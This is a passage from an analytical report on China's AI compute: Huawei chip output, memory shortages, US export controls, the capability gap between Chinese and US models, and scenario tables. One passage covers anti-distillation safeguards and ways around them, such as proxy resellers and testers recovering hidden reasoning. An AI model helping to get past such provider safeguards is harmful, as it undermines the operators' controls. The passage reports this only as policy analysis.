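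Poor software can lower performance more than a weak chip does. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which one program generated nearly five times as many tokens a second as another running the same model on the same type of Nvidia rack.

Switching from Nvidia to Huawei chips is getting easier. Earlier Ascend chips needed a programming style incompatible with Nvidia code, but the 950 has hardware support for the style that Nvidia's CUDA uses. DeepSeek and Huawei have also adapted the programming tool TileLang to a system of 128 Ascend 950s. According to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026), TileLang also supports Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips, so developers may be able to reuse more of their code when they change chips.

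Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, said AI coding tools were also cutting the time it takes to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks", according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*.

A company does most of this work once for each family of chips and can reuse it for later models. But a company that keeps its H800s while adding Ascends has to maintain two versions of its code. If it also buys from T-Head or Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, it needs more versions, because each maker has its own software.

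### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table groups them by the memory they use. The last column is based on the assumption that a 950 does half as much arithmetic as an H100 and a 910C does about three quarters as much.

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
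| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI expects 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of its estimates, Huawei's total is only 6% of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is rated roughly seven times as fast.

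Huawei's yearly output, though, nearly equals China's whole stock of American chips, which is about a million H100-equivalents. If that stock loses 5–10% of its capacity a year, Huawei's production could replace the losses about nine to 18 times over, at least in arithmetic speed.

The 950PR isn't much help for training, because its memory is less than half as fast as the 950DT's and Huawei designed it to process users' questions. That leaves about 750,000 chips with HBM from 2026. Cunningham estimates that pretraining a model the size of Kimi K3 in 90 days would take about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs. It would take about 8,900 H800s running at 35% of peak performance, as DeepSeek's did, so about three Ascends match one H800. By that ratio, the 750,000 chips could do as much pretraining as 250,000 H800s, about twice as many as China legally bought.

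Most of these chips will probably be used for work other than training. DeepSeek's planned inference centre alone would take 160,000 950DTs, half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Many buyers will compete for the rest, and a company needs tens of thousands in one place to train a flagship model. Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support a K3-scale programme, including its experiments.

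### The memory shortage

Huawei's output depends mainly on how much HBM it can get. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

About three quarters of the computing power of Huawei's HBM chips in 2026 comes from chips that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. As Chinese memory makers expand in 2027, much of their extra output will only replace that foreign memory.

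The main Chinese producer, CXMT, was using about 5,000 wafers (silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects this to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would rise to about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's.

That 1% is a low estimate of Huawei's total output because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips that use slower memory. But Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied it in 2028, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

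### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Chinese executives are more optimistic. Liang expects Huawei's chips to catch up with Nvidia's within a few years, and Tencent's Martin Lau predicts that American controls will speed up China's development of its own chips. Alibaba plans to mass-produce two new T-Head chips, the V900 and J900, in 2027, according to Global Times. Wu told investors that after 2027 the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips would probably come from T-Head, and that its best ones would go first to training Alibaba's models and to its closest partners.

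Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each of the next two generations, the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028. It also plans to link up to 8,192 chips in a single system at the end of 2026 and 15,488 a year later, while Nvidia's current racks link 72. Large systems could make up for some of each chip's weakness, but Huawei's links don't guarantee full speed between distant chips as Nvidia's do within a rack. Training software will therefore have to keep most traffic between neighbouring chips.

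Liang's forecast looks too optimistic. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and it expects the gap in peak speed to grow from about sevenfold now to 17.5-fold in 2027. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so most of the planned gains must come from putting more silicon in each package. Liang knows DeepSeek's needs better than outside analysts, but he was speaking to investors he hoped to raise money from.

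Wu's forecast is easier to believe, since Alibaba can favour its own chips without matching Nvidia. Memory supply may be the harder problem. Epoch AI expects Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others to compete with Huawei for CXMT's output, and assumes that Huawei's share will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. If T-Head expands as fast as Wu hopes, it may take some of the memory needed for the Ascend chips that DeepSeek is counting on.

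## Whether the existing chips can keep Chinese models near the frontier

The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, but the best Chinese models have mostly stayed within a year of the best American ones. The chips already in China can keep the gap that small only if there are enough of them for competitive training runs and their owners keep them working. In addition, either better methods must offset the growth in the compute that a competitive run needs, or Chinese-made chips must arrive in large numbers before the existing stock runs down.

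### How far behind Chinese models have been

Every model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from an American company. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) defines the backward-looking gap as the time since an American company released a model as good as today's best Chinese one. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese companies will need to match today's best American model. Nobody can measure it until they do. If a chip shortage is slowing Chinese companies now, the forward-looking gap has already grown, but the backward-looking gap will reflect this only after several more releases.

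A small difference in test scores can hide a large difference in ability, because strong models all score close to 100% on easier tests. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body, compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found them within three percentage points of each other on three sets of mathematics problems. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4-Pro 44%.

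The measured gap in months also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then finds the American model closest in ability. By this method, V4-Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4-Pro matched American models only two months older. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian researcher, found a similar pattern across Chinese models, which were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories may be training for the public tests unintentionally.

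Chinese models seem to have moved closer to the frontier in the first half of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December. NDTV reported a similar estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Comparison | Period | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best Chinese models | average since 2023 | 7 |
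| UK AI Security Institute, open models | most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, open models of any country | average since January 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute, open models | 2026 | 4–7 |

Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by late November the same firm scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, and that the gap could grow to nine months. Artificial Analysis changed its method between July and November, so the November scores alone aren't evidence that Chinese models have slipped.

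All of these figures compare public models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead to allow for stronger models held back from release.

### The stock is large enough

Chinese companies haven't needed the largest training runs to stay near the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index. Grok 3, released a month later, scored 138.7, though xAI used almost 90 times as much compute. If all 900,000 H100-equivalents in China ran for 90 days at 35% of peak, they would deliver 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 120 times the upper estimate of Kimi K3's training compute.

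No company could use the stock that way, because it has many owners and much of it serves users.

A large owner still has spare computing capacity, though. If a company holds a fifth of the stock, keeps half of its chips for research and training, and uses those chips for final training runs a fifth of the time, it could put 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP a year into final runs at 35% of peak performance. That is ten times the upper estimate for K3. No company has published its holdings, so the one-fifth share is a guess, and probably a high one. A start-up with a few thousand chips does not have this spare capacity.

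### Owners can keep it working

At losses of 5% to 10% a year, two thirds or more of today's chips would still work at the end of 2030. But a chip can become too old for frontier training before it breaks. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that recent generations of AI chips were used to train frontier models for about four years on average. The H100 and H800 belong to a generation that Nvidia launched in 2022, so by that measure they are near the end of their use in frontier training.

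Chinese owners have more reason than American ones to keep older chips in use, and these chips are less outdated than their age suggests. IFP estimates that an H200 does about 70% as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300 in the 8-bit format common in training. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful known clusters still ran mainly on chips from the H100's generation. A company that owns such chips can keep training on them, but each run needs more of them as models grow.

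### Better methods offset rising requirements

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen quickly. GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023 after 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Two years later, an updated DeepSeek-V3 scored 136.5 with a sixth of that training compute.

American companies use better methods too. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, cited by ChinaTalk, argues that there is little reason to expect a laboratory with few chips to find efficient methods sooner, since a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments.

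Optimists can answer that a follower saves compute by learning from the leader. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. Training data and reinforcement-learning environments also become far cheaper within months. Epoch AI suggests that the knowledge that something is possible may alone prompt other laboratories to try to reproduce it.

IFP estimates that distillation cuts China's lag behind the leading American laboratories by about 6.5 months, ChinaTalk reports. Those laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put China about 13 months behind, going by how ability has grown with compute. The remaining gap is close to the one Epoch AI measured. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology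 & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

The evidence behind these estimates is thin. IFP drew partly on DeepSeek's experiments training smaller models on R1's answers. In one, 800,000 examples raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, but a flagship model starts from a much higher level and has less to gain. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described in February "very mixed".

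Blocking distillation will help settle the disagreement. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI's testers used to recover its models' hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1%. Chinese companies still have ways around this. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and developers can see the code a model writes and the tools it uses even when its reasoning is hidden.

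### Chinese chips arrive in time

Huawei already runs one data centre about as powerful, on paper, as all the H800s China bought. Epoch AI estimates that the site, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of roughly 100,000 H100s. That is only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, so China's largest sites are still far behind. In late 2025, IFP did not expect Huawei to have a chip matching the H200 before the last quarter of 2027, and a shortage of fast memory limits how many good training chips it can make.

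Chinese chips could help without matching Nvidia's. If they took over the work of serving users, companies could use all their H100s and H800s for research and training. Handling the largest training runs would be harder. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance.

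### A scenario with no new American chips

Suppose that from December 2026 no American chips enter China and all overseas rentals end. The stock starts at 900,000 H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's median, and shrinks by 5% or 10% a year. The large owner described above starts with 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP a year for final runs, and this amount shrinks at the same rate as the stock. A competitive Chinese model takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP today, the upper estimate for K3, and the requirement rises fivefold a year, in line with compute growth in the leading runs.

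| End of year | Stock left at 5% loss | Stock left at 10% loss | Owner's compute for final runs, 5% / 10% loss (FLOP) | Compute a competitive model needs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 2027 | 855,000 | 810,000 | 1.9 / 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 812,000 | 729,000 | 1.8 / 1.6 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | 772,000 | 656,000 | 1.7 / 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

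The owner can train a competitive model at the end of 2027 but not at the end of 2028. By the end of 2029, a competitive model would need slightly more compute than the entire stock could deliver in 90 days.

The next table varies how fast the requirement grows and shows how many months pass before the owner falls short.

| Yearly growth in the compute a competitive model needs | Reason for the figure | Months at 5% loss | Months at 10% loss |
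|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | trend in the leading runs since 2020 | 17 | 16 |
| 3.9-fold | growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 20 | 19 |
| 2.6-fold | growth in the world's AI computing capacity | 27 | 26 |
| 1.7-fold | leaders' runs grow 5-fold, but Chinese methods become 3 times as efficient each year and the leaders' don't | 49 | 45 |

The result depends mainly on how fast requirements grow. Doubling the loss rate brings the date forward by about two weeks in the 5-fold case and by four months in the slowest one. The size of the stock also has little effect. Using Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, which raises the stock to 1.12 million, delays the date by less than two months in the 5-fold case.

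Chinese chips help more, but they don't change the conclusion in that case either. If they served all users, the owner would have twice as many chips for research and training, which would add five months. If the owner also received a fifth of Huawei's high-memory chip production at the 2026 rate, and trained on all of those chips, it would gain roughly three more months.

So the optimistic argument depends mainly on the leaders' training runs growing much more slowly, or on Chinese companies finding efficiency gains that American companies lack. Slower growth is quite possible, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. An efficiency advantage is harder to believe, because Chinese companies publish many of their methods. Drafting helps the argument only if it saves a larger share of compute every year.

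The scenario also overstates what the stock can support, because it covers only whether a company has enough compute for one final run, although its experiments need to grow as well. The estimate that 16 times less compute causes a 13-month delay implies that each halving of China's relative compute adds a little over three months. Losing all the rented chips would leave China with about 1.8 million H100-equivalents and set it back about two months. If the leaders' compute then grew fivefold in a year while Huawei added 880,000 H100-equivalents, China would fall about six more months behind. A seven-month gap would become about 15 months by the end of 2027, before counting any effect of blocked distillation. This conversion is rough, and it treats Huawei's chips as equal to Nvidia's.

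### Delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Two delays reported in November 2026 may be early signs of a wider gap, though only one of the models has missed a planned release date. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but hasn't. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the source said the new American rule on rented chips could delay that until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

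The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 wasn't ready that month. Blocked distillation could explain it, but so could an ordinary shortage of chips, since GLM-5.5 has four times as many parameters as GLM-5. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November by adapting its existing base model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in training a bigger model. However, Z.ai may have refined GLM-5.4 with data it had collected earlier.

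If Moonshot lost the computing capacity it rents abroad, Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027, according to a person with knowledge of the company's operations, who said capacity inside China couldn't replace it. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Another six-month gap would put the next major release in January 2027, but K3 came a year after K2, and a K4 in mid-2027 would match that interval. Blocked distillation has reportedly slowed Moonshot as well.

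Tencent's admission that its next Hunyuan model would take longer to train is better evidence about chips, because the company blamed computing power alone.

Blocking distillation should slow Chinese developers sooner than losing chips would, because it can delay an update within weeks, while losing chips delays pretraining runs that take months to plan and finish. IFP estimates that losing distillation entirely would eventually set China back 6.5 months, about three times the immediate delay from losing all rented chips. The delay from losing chips grows each year as the leaders expand, and the loss affects a company like Moonshot, which rents most of its computing, much more than the average company.

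### The dispute over whether the controls work

Supporters argue that the controls work with a delay. Chinese companies bought A800s, H800s and H20s while those were legal, then turned to smugglers and overseas data centres. On this view, the small gap of early 2026 reflects chips obtained before the rules or by getting around them. The controls began to take full effect only in November, when Washington restricted large rentals. CNAS (2026) argues that they have left China with a large and growing shortage of compute.

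Supporters also point to the effects of enforcement. Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments there. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that the United States would get 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, and about 12 times as much if smugglers took 4% of American output.

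Anthropic, which competes with the companies the controls would hold back, also wants them tightened and predicts that this could secure a commanding lead for democracies by 2028.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the controls failed and cost Nvidia its Chinese market. He wants to sell China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology. Nvidia would earn a lot from those sales, but people with no stake in them also expect the controls to speed up Chinese substitutes. Zhang Yi, founder of the Chinese research firm iiMedia, told AFP (via The Straits Times) that the new restrictions would put acute pressure on model training in the short term. He also called them "an accelerator" for domestic chips and predicted that the shift to those chips would become "irreversible" once Chinese hardware and software worked well together.

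IFP replies to Huang that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet the demand it already has, so American sales would add to China's computing power without taking business from Huawei. IFP also argues that Beijing would protect Huawei's orders whatever Washington allowed. Beijing has since held back most of the H200s that Washington approved, which supports the second argument.

IFP's reply addresses how many chips Huawei can make, but Huang is also concerned about software. A developer with enough Nvidia chips has little reason to rewrite its training code for Huawei's. DeepSeek and Alibaba are now doing that kind of work, which gives them less reason to return to Nvidia later.

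Huawei's output is evidence for both sides. In October 2025, IFP estimated that Huawei would likely make no more than the equivalent of 160,000 B300s in 2026, or about 610,000 H100s by IFP's conversion. Epoch AI's later estimate is 880,000 H100-equivalents. The difference comes from the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory and suits inference. Huawei found a way around the memory shortage for inference chips, as Huang's argument would predict, but American limits on fast memory still hold back its training chips.

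Huang objects to the limits on selling finished chips. Washington also restricts the machines and memory that Chinese factories need, which slows the substitutes he warns about. A government could therefore allow more Nvidia chip sales and keep the limits on machines and memory, or do the opposite.

Both sides could be right, because a chip shortage could hold Chinese models back in 2027 and still lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry by 2030. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects roughly this, with a wider gap in the near term and a Chinese industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. Several observations over the next two years would help show which effect is stronger.

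| What to watch | If controls work with a delay | If controls mainly speed up substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on private tests through 2027 | it widens well beyond eight months | it stays about the same |
| Models trained entirely on Chinese chips | they trail models trained on Nvidia chips | they match them |
| Huawei's output of high-memory chips | it stalls when stockpiled foreign memory runs out | it keeps growing with Chinese memory |
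| Chinese chip orders if Beijing releases the H200s in Hong Kong | Chinese chipmakers still sell everything they make | orders fall as buyers return to Nvidia |

The gap on private tests is the most direct measure, but both the rental rule and the blocking of distillation, which began only months earlier, would widen it. Comparing companies would help separate the two effects. Meituan trained its flagship model on Chinese chips and DeepSeek has its own cluster, while Moonshot depends on chips abroad. If all three fall behind by similar amounts, the blocking of distillation is the more likely cause, but if Moonshot falls much further behind than the others, the rental rule is.
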